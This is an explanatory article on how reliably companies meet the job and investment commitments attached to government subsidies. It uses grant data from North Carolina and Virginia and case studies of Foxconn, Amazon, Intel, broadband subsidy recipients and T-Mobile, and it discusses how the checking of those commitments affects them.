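A pass rate treats a company that created 95 of 100 promised jobs the same as one that created none. The share of promised jobs that companies create is more useful to a town deciding how many houses or school places it will need. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Economic Development Grant Report* (2024) gives the figures for grants that had ended by June 2024. Most of the job counts date from the end of 2022.

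| How the grant ended | Grants | Jobs required | Jobs created | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 50 | 14,967 | 19,172 | 128% |
| Terminated after some payments | 96 | 31,422 | 17,907 | 57% |
| Terminated before any payment | 91 | 31,707 | 2,298 | 7% |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 3,140 | None reported | – |
| All ended grants | 253 | 81,236 | 39,377 | 48% |

The failed grants did produce some jobs. The department's 2016 study found that companies in the first 79 terminated grants had reported 8,900 jobs in the year before the grant ended, 41% of what they had projected. Companies report job numbers only while the grant lasts, so nobody knows how many of those jobs remained afterward.

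Results are similar in other programmes. North Carolina also runs the One North Carolina Fund, which pays smaller grants in instalments as companies hire. More than half of its finished grants closed without paying anything, yet companies in the fund together created 56% of the jobs they had promised. In Virginia, companies created 52% of the promised jobs under the Commonwealth's Development Opportunity Fund, the state's largest multi-company grant programme, and 53% under the Virginia Jobs Investment Program.

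A fair first guess is therefore that a large batch of ordinary deals will create about half of the promised jobs. This is a poor guess for any single deal, because some companies exceed their targets and others barely start. Some batches do much worse. Projects backed by Virginia's Tobacco Region Opportunity Fund created only 22% of their promised jobs, even though 34% of the projects met their job goals, which suggests that the projects with the biggest targets fell furthest short. According to the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, the deals that make front pages in Michigan created only one in eleven of the promised jobs.

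### Why companies invest more reliably than they hire

In Virginia, 63% of projects met their goals for investment or other spending, 41% met their goals for average wages and 28% met their job goals. (It is a coincidence that 63% is also the rate at which listed companies met their job targets.)

The overall gap between investment and jobs partly comes from one programme, the Virginia Jobs Investment Program, which gave grants to most of the projects that met their investment goals. Without that programme, the rates are about 41% for investment and 31% for jobs. But there is also a gap in the Commonwealth's Development Opportunity Fund, where the same companies made both promises. Of its 177 projects, 38% met their investment goals and 23% met their job goals.

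According to Business North Carolina (2026), the credit-monitoring company Credit Karma pledged in 2020 to invest $13.2 million in its Charlotte offices and create 400 jobs. It invested $60.3 million but hired 254 people. The company told the state that its revenue had grown more slowly than expected, and the state withheld that year's payment.

Timing is part of the explanation. A company spends most of the promised investment early, while it is still optimistic, and cannot easily get the money back. It hires later and more gradually, and can stop if sales disappoint. Governments also check investment and job promises differently. North Carolina requires companies to report their investment only once, usually at the end of the build-up period, but counts their jobs every year. Once a company has invested the promised total, it has kept that promise for good, but it can still break its job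 promise in any later year.

New equipment may also replace workers. Corning reported about $180 million of investment under one North Carolina grant, but the state certified no new jobs for 2023 or 2024, and the grant ended in November 2025. Machines may not be the reason, because North Carolina usually credits new positions only if a company retains its existing workforce, and Corning may not have done so. Similarly, Volvo delivered 59% of the promised investment but 8% of the promised jobs under a custom grant that Virginia cancelled.

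Finally, companies may set easier targets for investment than for hiring. Credit Karma spent more than four times what it had pledged, so the pledge was probably low. Officials like to announce large numbers of jobs, which gives companies a reason to make ambitious hiring pledges while keeping their spending pledges modest. The state figures aren't enough to tell this explanation apart from the others.

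Promises about average wages are easier to keep than promises about headcount, because a company can reach the wage target with a few well-paid staff. Projects in the Commonwealth's Development Opportunity Fund together paid 136% of the promised average wage but created about half of the promised jobs. A company that announces it has "exceeded its investment and wage commitments" may still have missed its jobs target, so a reporter should ask how many people work there.

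### Companies that are more likely to deliver

Raghunandan and his co-authors also examined which kinds of listed companies met their targets. They expected profitable, growing companies with little debt to do better, because a subsidy covers only part of a project and the company has to find the rest of the money. Those companies did do better.

Companies that had broken federal labour laws more often in the state paying the subsidy were less likely to meet their targets. The researchers' explanation is that many subsidies require good jobs, and an employer that relies on cheap labour has to spend more than its rivals to create them. One Florida fund, for example, required recipients to pay at least 125% of the state's average private-sector wage. The data also cannot rule out the possibility that a company which ignores labour law takes its other obligations lightly.

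Companies that had donated to campaigns for state office and received their subsidies in a re-election year were 13.7 to 15.8 percentage points less likely to meet their job targets. The researchers suspect that officials award some of these subsidies for political rather than economic reasons.

Other research has found similar results. *Political Connections and the Effectiveness of US State Government Resource Allocation* found that companies with ties to state politicians were more than three times as likely as others to receive an incentive, but that recipients without such ties had 1.5 to 2 times as much job growth afterwards. In *Political Connections, Allocation of Stimulus Spending, and the Jobs Multiplier*, Choi, Penciakova and Saffie (2024) studied the US stimulus programme that followed the financial crisis. They found that companies that had donated to the winners of close state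 elections created fewer jobs. Because luck largely decides who wins close elections, this is better evidence of a causal effect than comparing donors with other companies, although stimulus spending is not the same as a job subsidy.

Press releases are a weaker clue. Companies that publicise their subsidies miss their targets more often, probably because those targets are more ambitious. An analyst who has already marked a company down for an ambitious target should not mark it down again for its press release.

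ESG ratings don't show whether a company kept its earlier promises. Even the parts that measure effects on the community were no higher for companies that had met their job targets. Later subsidies are a better clue, because companies that had met their targets received them more often, especially from the same state and in later years, when officials were more likely to know how the first deal had turned out. But many companies win repeat subsidies for other reasons, so an analyst should look for the compliance record itself.

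A company's record can be mixed. In 2025 North Carolina was still paying Corning and its optical subsidiary under several grants, but another grant had ended in 2019 and the state was about to lose the $180 million project too. Failures also come in clusters. Five grants to GKN Driveline, which makes car parts, ended between November 2019 and January 2021. An analyst should count these as closer to one failure than five, because the same business trouble probably caused most of them.

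### Choosing a comparison group

When choosing a comparison group, matching the type of promise is more important than matching the company. A forecast about jobs should use a base rate for jobs, even if the press release only gives a figure for investment. A promise to maintain 500 jobs until 2036 should be compared with North Carolina's old grants, and a promise to reach 500 by 2029 with Virginia's. The group should also use the same threshold for success as the forecast and include projects that collapsed before they began.

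A base rate drawn only from boom years will be too high for a ten-year promise, which has a good chance of spanning a recession. The listed-company study includes the 2008 crisis, and Virginia's figures include the pandemic.

The more closely past promises match the one being judged, the fewer there usually are. Virginia's Transportation Partnership Opportunity Fund had six completed projects, of which one met its job goal. A seventh project that met its goal would raise the rate from 17% to 29%, so the rate is nearly useless by itself. The 177 projects in the Commonwealth's Development Opportunity Fund give a much steadier rate. When the closest group has fewer than about twenty cases, it is safer to start with the rate for a broader group and adjust it slightly toward the closer group's rate.

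All of these deals were formal agreements, and in most the government could withhold or reclaim something of value. That makes them a poor comparison group for a voluntary pledge, which has neither feature.

Suppose a profitable listed manufacturer promises Virginia 200 new jobs in return for a grant from the Commonwealth's Development Opportunity Fund. Going by the fund's record, the company has a 23% chance of reaching its target in full. Going by the study of listed companies, the chance is 63%. The fund's record covers the same state and type of deal and uses the same strict pass mark, but the study covers companies more like this one. The study's figure is probably an upper bound, and it includes promises to retain jobs, which are often easier to keep. An estimate of around 40%, somewhat closer to the fund's figure, therefore seems reasonable.

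If the manufacturer had also donated to state campaigns and won the grant in a re-election year, the estimate should fall from 40% to about 30%. The researchers measured the 15-point effect in a group where 63% succeeded, so it amounted to about a quarter of the success rate. Taking a quarter off 40% leaves 30%, whereas subtracting the full 15 points would lower the estimate too much. If the company is also heavily indebted, the analyst might go a little lower, but the published summaries don't give the size of that effect.

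Based on the fund's record, the town might expect about 100 of the 200 jobs. It should still prepare for both extremes, since the company may well hire more than 200 people if it gets going, or hardly anyone if it doesn't.

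## Judging the largest subsidy deals

A megadeal is a very large subsidy package for one company's project, usually worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Base rates for ordinary grants are a weaker guide to megadeals, because governments write the terms of each megadeal for a single company. Virginia calls these packages custom grants, and its legislature must approve each one. JLARC puts the average custom grant at $73 million, compared with $184,000 for the state's other grants. Custom grants also cost more per expected job, about $20,600 compared with $4,800.

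There are few past megadeals to learn from. Between 2002 and 2016, only 639 new workplaces with at least 1,000 employees opened in the United States, compared with about nine million with fewer than 100. That is less than one a year for the average state, and several states may want the same project, so the company has a strong bargaining position. It also usually has more experience than the officials it negotiates with. The typical listed company that won a company-specific subsidy in those years had about 34,000 employees.

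Officials also have more to lose when a large deal fails. Few voters notice when a $184,000 grant fails, but a governor who called a special session of the legislature for one factory will be asked about it for years. The governor's side therefore has a reason to accept new terms rather than let the deal fail publicly.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

Early in 2017 the Taiwanese electronics maker Foxconn, best known for assembling iPhones, announced plans to build a factory in the United States. Several states made offers. According to Smathers, in *Outfoxed or Conning Ourselves*, Michigan's bid was nominally about $800 million larger than Wisconsin's, but Foxconn wanted cash, and Michigan offered only about $1.2 billion of it. A Foxconn negotiator texted a Wisconsin official, "Give us 200m upfront then it's a done deal."

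Wisconsin won the Foxconn plant, which was to make liquid-crystal display panels. Foxconn said it would invest about $10 billion and eventually employ 13,000 people. In September 2017 the state passed a law creating a tax-credit programme for a single manufacturing zone, and in November it signed a fifteen-year contract worth up to $2.85 billion, or about $219,000 per promised job. Foxconn could earn credits worth 17% of each eligible employee's wages, up to $100,000 of pay, and 15% of its investment. If the credits exceeded its tax bill, the state would pay the difference in cash. Five years earlier, the retailer Kohl's had signed a similar contract with Wisconsin for credits worth 5% or 6% of wages and 8.5% of investment.

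Foxconn could fall far short of its plans and still collect subsidies. WisPolitics reports that the project was supposed to have 2,080 full-time jobs and more than $3 billion of investment by the end of 2019. The contract's minimum for that year was 520 jobs, a quarter of the plan.

Foxconn missed even the minimums. It reported 189 jobs for 2018, but the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the state agency in charge of the deal, found only 113 eligible, according to the Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2019). The minimum was 260, so WEDC awarded no credits. For 2019, Foxconn reported 688 employees and WEDC counted 281 jobs. WEDC also concluded that Foxconn had not started building the kind of factory described in the contract, according to the Legislative Audit Bureau's 2020 report. The company had put up buildings,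 including one of nearly a million square feet, but not the promised display plant. WEDC again awarded no credits. Foxconn called the decision a surprise "that threatens good faith negotiations".

In April 2021 Wisconsin and Foxconn replaced their contract. The new one offered up to $80 million for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment by the end of 2025. It no longer required a display factory, only a "technology and manufacturing ecosystem", a phrase that could cover almost anything Foxconn chose to make. It also applied from January 2020, so they set the minimum for 2020 after the year had ended.

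The table compares the eligible jobs with the minimums in both contracts. The figures come from the state's auditors, Racine County, WPR, Urban Milwaukee and WEDC (2025).

| Year | Minimum jobs, 2017 contract | Minimum jobs, 2021 contract | Eligible jobs | Credits earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 260 | – | 113 | None |
| 2019 | 520 | – | 281 | None |
| 2020 | 1,820 | 481 | 579 | $28.8 million |
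| 2021 | 3,640 | 747 | 768 | $8.6 million |
| 2022 | 5,200 | 918 | 1,029 | $6.3 million |
| 2023 | 7,150 | 1,042 | 1,114 | $8.7 million |
| 2024 | 7,800 | 1,163 | 1,242 | $10.5 million |

Foxconn met the new minimum every year, though never by more than 111 jobs. The Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022) confirms that in 2021 the company exceeded the minimum by 21 jobs and collected every dollar available. A record that started in 2020 would show Foxconn always complying, even though it had created fewer than one in ten of the jobs it originally promised to win the deal.

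The $2.77 billion saving that Governor Tony Evers announced (Urban Milwaukee's *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*) is the difference between the maximum subsidies under the old and new contracts. Wisconsin would have paid the old maximum only if Foxconn had built its factory and hired thousands of people, which looked very unlikely by 2021. With the headcounts in the table, Foxconn would have earned nothing under the old contract, but it had earned $62.9 million under the new one by the end of 2024. In return, the state no longer risked a huge bill if Foxconn revived its plans, and the better terms may have persuaded the company to keep hiring.

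### What Foxconn cost local government

The state lost little on the original contract because it paid only after Foxconn performed, but local governments had to spend first. Mount Pleasant, the village where Foxconn was building, has an annual budget of just over $15 million. It and Racine County approved a $911 million package that included land, roads, water and sewers, according to Urban Milwaukee's *What Foxconn Will Cost Taxpayers*. By the end of 2019 the project had used $256 million, and the estimated total had fallen to $808 million. Wisconsin had agreed to cover 40% of the cost if the village and county couldn't pay. Fortune (2022) reported that residents feared Foxconn would leave them with hundreds of millions of dollars of debt.

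So far Foxconn has paid what it owes them. It put up $60 million at the start and guaranteed that from 2023 to 2047 it would pay as much property tax as a $1.4 billion campus would generate, whatever it built. The campus is worth much less, so Foxconn made extra payments of $14.3 million for 2023 and $15 million for 2024, according to *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026). The village's spokesman said this showed the company was meeting its financial commitments, which is true, although the payments are due only because the development fell short.

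Mount Pleasant was also lucky to find a replacement for Foxconn, and another village with the same contract might not find one. Microsoft is building data centres on much of the land once meant for Foxconn, and the village may be able to pay off the debt seven to 14 years early (Urban Milwaukee's *Mount Pleasant Approves Microsoft Deal on Foxconn Land*).

### Foxconn's new promise

In November 2025, five weeks before the deadline for the 1,454 jobs, WEDC approved a second rewrite. Foxconn can now earn up to $96 million in total if it has 2,616 jobs and has invested $1.2 billion by the end of 2029. WEDC advertised 1,374 new jobs, counting from the 1,242 it had verified for 2024. But Foxconn had already promised 1,454 jobs in 2021, so 212 of the 1,374 were not new commitments. The company did better on investment, spending nearly $717 million by the end of 2024, more than the 2021 contract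 required.

In September 2026 Foxconn had more than 1,000 employees in the county and planned to add about 700 by mid-2027, according to *Foxconn Claims It Will Add 700 Jobs in Wisconsin* (Schulz, 2026). The architect's project manager, who presented the plan, called the number an estimate. This promise looks more believable than the one from 2017 because Foxconn now makes servers for artificial intelligence in Wisconsin, its chief executive reports "extremely strong" demand, and it needs to roughly double an existing workforce instead of building one from nothing. If it succeeds, it will have a fifth of the 13,000 jobs it promised in 2017.

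### Amazon's second headquarters

Amazon's public contest for its second headquarters drew 238 proposals, and in 2018 the company chose Arlington, Virginia, as one of the winners. Virginia's grant is worth up to $750 million. According to JLARC, Amazon will receive the full amount only if it invests at least $2 billion and creates 37,850 jobs that pay an average of at least $150,000. The full grant comes to about $19,800 per job, less than a tenth of what Wisconsin first offered Foxconn per job.

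Virginia's grant payments to Amazon are scheduled to begin in fiscal year 2027, which started in July 2026, and end in 2043. Amazon therefore had to spend years hiring before it could collect any of the grant. If it had abandoned the project in 2022, Virginia would have had no grant money to recover.

The number of jobs is less certain. When Amazon opened the first offices in 2023, it said that about 8,000 people were assigned to them, roughly a fifth of the full target, and it had already postponed the next phase of construction. JLARC's November 2025 review did not yet score the project against its goals. Because Virginia reduces this kind of award when a company falls short, Amazon could stop well below 37,850 jobs and still receive a reduced award. Amazon will very probably still employ thousands of people in Arlington in 2030, but a forecaster should estimate separately whether it will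 ever reach 37,850.

### Virginia's other custom deals

JLARC lists 15 incentives that Virginia tailored to individual companies between fiscal years 2015 and 2024, including one for Amazon's headquarters. One of the 15, for the wind-turbine maker Siemens Gamesa, was technically a bond authorisation. The sample is small, but it does not depend on which deals made the news.

| Status | Factories and other production | Offices and technology |
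|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Micron, Volvo, Siemens Gamesa, Blue Star, Morgan Olson | None |
| Fully paid, all goals met | None | Amazon Web Services |
| Neither cancelled nor fully paid | Rocket Lab, Merck, Huntington Ingalls, LEGO | Amazon headquarters, Microsoft, CoStar, Wells Fargo, CMA CGM |

Virginia has cancelled five of the 15, or 33%. Only six have ended, and five of those failed, or 83%. As with North Carolina's grants, the true failure rate probably lies between those two percentages.

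All five cancelled projects involved manufacturing: memory chips, trucks, wind-turbine parts, medical gloves and delivery vans. If cancellations fell at random on the 15 deals, the chance of all five landing on the nine production projects would be only about 4%. That is suggestive, but a pattern noticed after looking at the data is less reliable than such a figure implies, and some of the office projects could still fail in the years they have left. One sensible explanation is that a factory is built for particular products, so if demand for them disappears, most of the jobs do too. A large office employer can use the same offices for different staff. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, created 1,682 jobs, 12% more than it had promised.

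The labels "cancelled" and "fully paid" can be misleading. JLARC applies both to Micron's $70 million grant, since Virginia paid the money and later took back $38.2 million. Micron had invested $2.1 billion, 70% of its target, but created only 415 jobs, 38% of its target. Siemens Gamesa's project brought no jobs or investment to its intended site. Both projects count as failures, even though Micron's gave Manassas a large factory expansion.

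### When the government changes its policy

So far the companies have been the ones to change course. In federal deals, the government often does so too.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered chipmakers grants for building factories in the United States. In November 2024 the federal government awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion, to be paid as the company reached agreed milestones. Intel had announced two factories in Ohio in early 2022 and expected to begin production there in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed completion of the first factory until 2030. The delay was mostly due to Intel's own problems, since it was losing money and did not have enough customers to fill the new factories.

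In August 2025 the government converted $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants, plus $3.2 billion from a defence programme, into a stake of about 10% in Intel. It also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received, and dropped the project milestones. If the Ohio factories never open, Intel will still have failed to do what it announced, but the government has already removed much of the penalty.

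Electric-vehicle and battery plants suffered from a different kind of change, in federal policy. In July 2025 Congress set the tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of new electric cars to expire at the end of September. Many companies had planned their plants when the credit was expected to last until 2032. The battery maker AESC had already paused work on a $1.6 billion plant in South Carolina in June, blaming uncertainty about policy and the market. In December 2025 Ford said a Tennessee plant it had been building for electric trucks would make petrol ones instead, starting in 2029.

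A company that no longer wants a plant has a reason to blame Washington, so the order of events matters. Freyr cancelled a $2.6 billion battery factory in Georgia in February 2025, soon after the change of president, but it was already moving into another business and had agreed the previous November to buy a solar-panel factory in Texas. If competitors selling similar products under the same rules kept building, the policy is unlikely to be the whole reason for a cancellation. Blaming policy is most convincing when the government withdrew support it had specifically promised to the project, and less convincing when a new law only made customers harder to find.

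If Congress changes the law and forces a company to break its promise of 2,000 jobs, the town is no better off than if the company had chosen to break it. The cause matters more for judging the company's next promise, because a forced failure is weaker evidence of how the company will behave under stable rules.

A forecaster can estimate the two risks separately. Suppose a battery maker has a 50% chance of reaching its job target if federal policy stays the same and a 10% chance if it changes, and there is a 30% chance of a change before the deadline. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. In a state with five battery plants, one law could also cause all five to fail at once.

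### Comparing winners with runners-up

Case studies can show what happened in the place that won a project, but not what would have happened there without it. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing the winning county with the runner-up. The runner-up is a much better comparison than the average American county, which is far smaller and more rural. They collected 543 company-specific subsidy deals from 2002 to 2016, and for about half of them they found a runner-up named in news articles or press releases.

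For deals signed up to 2012, the economists measured employment in the company's broad industry in both counties, before the deal and four to six years after it. On average, the winner gained 661 more jobs than the runner-up, a little over half of the 1,233 the companies had promised. Ordinary state grants produce a similar share of promised jobs. But the economists' main estimate, which follows employment year by year, is roughly 1,500 jobs, about as many as the companies had promised. The evidence is compatible with megadeals delivering, on average, either half of the promised jobs or nearly all of them.

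Results also varied widely around the averages, with the winner ending up thousands of jobs ahead in some pairs and thousands behind in others. Some of this variation has nothing to do with the subsidised company, because the figures cover every employer in its industry. If a car maker hires the 2,000 people it promised while an older car plant nearby closes, the county may show no gain. The method is therefore better for judging megadeals as a group than for deciding whether a particular company kept its promise.

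The economists found little sign that the deals created jobs in other industries, although officials often defend megadeals by predicting that suppliers and restaurants will follow. A gain over the runner-up also doesn't show that the subsidy was needed. JLARC cites national research suggesting that 75% to 98% of subsidised projects would have gone ahead without the incentive.

### Making an estimate from so few cases

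Foxconn is the best-known megadeal partly because it went so badly, so treating it as typical would be a mistake. It shows that a company can win a package worth billions of dollars and then create less than a tenth of the promised jobs, and that a rewritten contract can turn a long run of failures into a perfect compliance record. One case cannot show how often either happens. It is also hard to tell which feature of the deal was responsible, because the minimums were low and, within four years, the product changed, Wisconsin elected a new governor and a pandemic began.

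Virginia's sample is fairer but small. Five of its 15 deals were cancelled, and if the 15 were a random draw from a much larger number, that would be consistent with a true cancellation rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The deals also aren't fully independent, since several went through the same pandemic. Comparing Foxconn in Wisconsin with Amazon in Virginia shows that late payment limits what a state loses when a company doesn't hire, but the two states differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that late payment makes companies hire.

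Because there is so little evidence about the largest deals, it is safer to start from the rates for ordinary deals and adjust them modestly. A profitable listed manufacturer with an ordinary Virginia grant had perhaps a 40% chance of meeting its job target in full. If the same company promised 3,000 jobs at a new factory in return for $150 million, a reasonable estimate would be about 30%. The estimate is lower because the target is more ambitious, production projects have done badly among Virginia's custom deals, and the longer schedule leaves more time for demand or federal policy to change. It should be higher if the company is expanding a plant that already has customers, as Foxconn is now, and lower if the company hasn't decided what the factory will make.

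Forecasters should also specify which version of the promise they are predicting. Foxconn's original contract set a minimum of 3,640 jobs for 2021, which was later reduced to 747. A 2017 forecast that the company would meet its 2021 minimum would have been wrong under the original target but right under the revised one.

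## Finding out who checks the company's claims

Foxconn reported enough jobs in Wisconsin in 2019 to exceed its minimum, but the state checked and found fewer than half as many eligible jobs, which put the company below it. If Wisconsin had accepted the company's figure, an analyst reading the official record would have thought hiring was going fairly well.

Verification gives a company more reason to keep its promises and makes any success it reports more believable. Both effects depend on who does the checking and what evidence they can see.

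### Five ways of checking, from weakest to strongest

The weakest arrangement is to require no report. The government then learns only of obvious failures, such as a factory closing, and a company that is 100 jobs short doesn't have to do anything to hide the shortfall.

Requiring the company to report its own results is better, because companies often admit that they have failed. Foxconn's own count for 2018, for example, was below that year's minimum. A written report also puts the company's figure on record, so somebody may test it later. But a company can pass this check without lying if it counts part-time staff, contractors or people at another site and doesn't mention it.

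In a desk review, an official at the agency reads the company's report and the documents that came with it. This catches arithmetic mistakes, missing paperwork and positions that plainly don't meet the contract's definition of a job. Its weakness is that the company chooses which documents to submit.

Payroll and tax records are stronger evidence because the company prepared them for another purpose. The campaign group Good Jobs First recommends checking job claims against unemployment insurance records. Employers pay tax on the workers they list there, so a company that invented 200 employees would have to file a false return and pay tax on them. These records are less useful for spotting real jobs that shouldn't count. They usually show wages but not hours, and they may not show where each person works, so a company could still appear to keep its promise by transferring staff from another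 site in the same state.

The strongest check is an audit by an outsider who can visit the site, choose which files to open and talk to staff. Such an auditor can find out whether the 200 workers are at the right plant and whether the plant makes what the company promised. An outside firm that reads only what the company sends it is doing a desk review. A company's best defence is to control the audit, for example by choosing a friendly firm, limiting the questions, or bringing in temporary staff for the week of the visit.

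This order is only a rough guide, because the evidence also has to suit the promise. Payroll records are better evidence of headcount than a factory tour is, but they can't be used to check a promise about internet speeds.

### How many state programmes checked

*Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012), a Good Jobs First report, is the best-known count of these arrangements, though it is old. It covers 238 major subsidy programmes across all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In 23 of them, companies did not have to report their results. In another 67, companies reported but no agency independently verified their reports. The other 148 programmes, or 62%, had some kind of verification. South Carolina and the District of Columbia verified nothing in any of the five programmes examined in each.

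The researchers had also hoped to measure how willing agencies were to act on failures. Many agencies said they had no data or would not share it. Some officials seemed to exaggerate how tough they were, while others played it down, apparently because they feared looking hostile to business.

These figures are too old to quote as current. More than 21 states passed new or stronger disclosure laws in the five years after 2012, according to a count cited by De Simone and colleagues. Good Jobs First's *Nearly All States Disclose Some Development Deals* (2014) is newer, but it covers what states publish, not whether agencies check it. It found that three-quarters of major programmes did not publish the number of jobs created or workers trained. An agency can check a company's figures and keep them private, or publish figures that it never checked. Asking the agency how it verifies results in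 the programme concerned is safer than relying on a national average.

### Internet companies and the addresses they certified

Researchers rarely get to test thousands of a company's claims one by one, but they could with the Connect America Fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, used the fund to pay internet companies to serve mostly rural homes that had no broadband. A company had to offer download speeds of at least 10 megabits per second at each address it took money for. It could count an address as served if it could connect the home within ten business days of a request.

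The companies certified the addresses themselves. Each year the fund's administrator, the non-profit Universal Service Administrative Company, checked a random sample by asking for documents. It accepted a screenshot of the company's website, a customer's bill, or an internal email in which engineers released the address to the sales team. It also required speed tests, but companies ran them from existing customers' homes, so the tests could not detect a home with no service.

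Manda, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet Access*, used software to enter addresses into the companies' public websites, as a person shopping for broadband would, and record the plans on offer. They tested 409,268 certified addresses in 15 states, covering the three companies that had received the most money and one smaller company. To avoid looking only at well-populated places, they sampled at least 30 addresses in each small census area, or all of them if there were fewer.

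Only 55% of the certified addresses were served, and 33% had a plan that met the minimum speed. (The paper sometimes describes the 33% as a share of the served addresses, but its breakdown of speeds fits a share of all certified addresses.) The companies kept to the price limit, charging $30 to $55 a month for the basic speed, but the cap of about $89 was easy to meet.

CenturyLink served 90% of the addresses it had certified, Consolidated 84%, Frontier 71% and AT&T 32%. All four had the same administrator and rules, so weak checking did not make every company fail. Its main effect was that nobody noticed which ones had. Even CenturyLink, which did best overall, served none of the 980 addresses the researchers tested in New Jersey.

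The administrator accepted screenshots from the same kind of website that the researchers used, but it also accepted internal company emails, so a company could get an address approved even if its own website would have rejected it. If the administrator had required a screenshot for every address it sampled, it might have found many of these failures itself.

The choice of sample also matters. In eight of the nine states where the researchers studied AT&T, its service was better in more densely populated areas, so an inspector who stayed near the cities would have overestimated its quality.

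AT&T also certified exactly 10 megabits per second at every address in the sample, although its website offered speeds from under 1 to 5,000. When every figure in a report equals the minimum requirement, there is reason to suspect that nobody measured them.

The 55% is still an estimate. A company's website may wrongly show that service is unavailable at a home the company could connect, and a company may have stopped offering service since it certified the address. The speed result is less certain, particularly for Frontier, where only 15% of addresses passed. More than half of Frontier's addresses had only a plan with no guaranteed speed. The researchers counted these as failures, though some of the connections may be fast enough. On the other hand, advertised speeds are often higher than the speeds people get. The four companies were not a random sample of the 819 that received money.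 But any errors would have to be very large to bring AT&T's figure up to an acceptable level.

### Reporting to legislators and reporting to the public

Some state laws require agencies that award subsidies to report them to another part of the government, usually the legislature. Others require the agencies to publish them. The final version of *Tax Subsidy Disclosure and Local Economic Effects* (De Simone, Lester and Raghunandan, 2025) compares the two kinds of law.

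The study covers 48,243 subsidies that companies in 27 states received between 2008 and 2015, worth nearly $15 billion in total. Most were fairly small tax breaks and grants, and the researchers left out megadeals. For awards this small, nobody knows which county was the runner-up. The researchers instead compared counties where a company had already received a subsidy with counties where one would receive a subsidy later. In simplified form, the 2022 version of the study estimated this equation:

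next year's employment = a × subsidy + b × (subsidy × disclosure) + county effect + state-and-year effect + other local conditions

Employment is in logarithms, so a and b are roughly percentage changes. The gain after a subsidy without disclosure is a, and b is the extra gain with disclosure. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as size. The state-and-year effect removes anything that affected a whole state in a particular year, such as a recession or a change in its tax rate.

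Subsidies did more for local employment where the law required agencies to report them inside government. The average county could have had the same number of jobs with 1.2 to 1.7 fewer follow-up subsidies, saving $419 million to $594 million across all the counties. Texas McCombs' *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching*, a summary from De Simone's university, puts the saving at up to $8,100 per new job. De Simone says one subsidy with internal monitoring does as much good as two without it.

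Laws requiring public disclosure had little effect. The researchers think this is because agencies shifted subsidies to programmes the laws did not cover and disclosed the rest too slowly for outsiders to follow the decisions as they happened, De Simone writes in Bloomberg Tax's *Billion-Dollar State Tax Subsidies Call for Better Sunshine Laws* (2025). Georgia's law requires the state to post finished projects online within five business days, but the department then removes them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hidden Tax Breaks Still Used by Many States to Lure Big Business*.

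It is less clear why internal reporting helps. An agency that has to answer to legislators may monitor companies more closely. De Simone also suggests that better monitoring might deter weak companies from applying. In that case, promises would become more reliable without any single company behaving better.

Like the 2022 version, the study measured county employment, not whether companies kept particular promises. A company could miss its target while the county gained jobs, or meet it by hiring people away from nearby employers. A report to the legislature also doesn't mean that anyone has checked payroll records.

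The laws also may not have caused the whole difference. About 93% of the states, probably 25 of the 27, had an internal reporting law at some point in the period, which left very few states without one for comparison. States that require such reports may also choose projects more carefully. The state-and-year effect doesn't solve this problem, because it removes differences in a state's overall employment but not in how well its subsidies work. The 2022 version classified disclosure differently and found gains only where companies had made specific job commitments, so the results depend partly on how the researchers classify the laws.

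A duty to report to the legislature is a modest sign that a company will keep its promises. An analyst can infer very little from a public database of subsidies before checking how recent the entries are.

### T-Mobile's network and T-Mobile's jobs

When T-Mobile sought approval to buy Sprint, it made promises about its network and about jobs, and regulators checked the two very differently. T-Mobile and Sprint gave the network targets in a 2019 letter to the FCC, *Applications of T-Mobile US, Inc. and Sprint Corporation for Consent to Transfer*, and the FCC made them conditions of its approval that November.

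| Share of the US population | Target for April 2023 | Reported by January 2024 | Target for April 2026 | Reported for March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-band 5G coverage | 97% | 98% | 99% | 98.45% |
| Mid-band 5G coverage | 75% | About 90% | 88% | 94.75% |
| Downloads of at least 50 megabits per second | 75% | Met | 99% | – |
| Downloads of at least 100 megabits per second | 63% | Met | 90% | – |

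Low-band signals travel far, and mid-band signals carry more data. The results come from Fierce Network's *T-Mobile chronicles 5G achievements since Sprint merger* and Communications Daily's *T-Mobile* (2025). T-Mobile also reported meeting its three-year speed targets for rural areas.

T-Mobile had to prove its speeds by measuring them from cars, using a method agreed with the FCC and overseen by an independent third party. The cars took about five million measurements on a grid of 500-metre squares covering 96% of the population, and executives had to certify the results. If T-Mobile missed a 2026 target, it would owe between $25 million and $2.4 billion, depending on how badly it missed, and it could have to pay again until it met the target. If it had stopped at 98.45% low-band coverage, it would have owed the minimum. The FCC may reduce the payment or extend the deadline for events such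 as natural disasters. T-Mobile's report on the 2026 targets is due by the beginning of January 2027.

This verification was much better than the Connect America Fund's, but T-Mobile still had a lot of control over it. The company paid for the tests, could use its own staff to run them, and chose the monitor, Comsearch. It also removed the number of 5G sites from the public version of its report, so outsiders cannot check that target.

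The jobs promise was bolder. In *Just the Facts on Jobs* (2019), a post on T-Mobile's website, its chief executive, John Legere, wrote that the merged company would be "jobs-positive from Day One and every day thereafter". He told Congress the same in *Testimony of John Legere* (2019), forecasting about 3,600 extra employees in the first year and more than 11,000 by 2024. The progress report T-Mobile sent to the FCC did not cover jobs.

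Journalists counted the jobs instead. In April 2023 the news site GeekWire found that T-Mobile had 9,000 fewer employees than it and Sprint had before they merged, according to Techdirt's *T-Mobile Simply Lies When Pressed About 9,000 Lost Jobs* (2023). Later that year T-Mobile announced it would cut another 5,000 jobs, or 7% of its staff.

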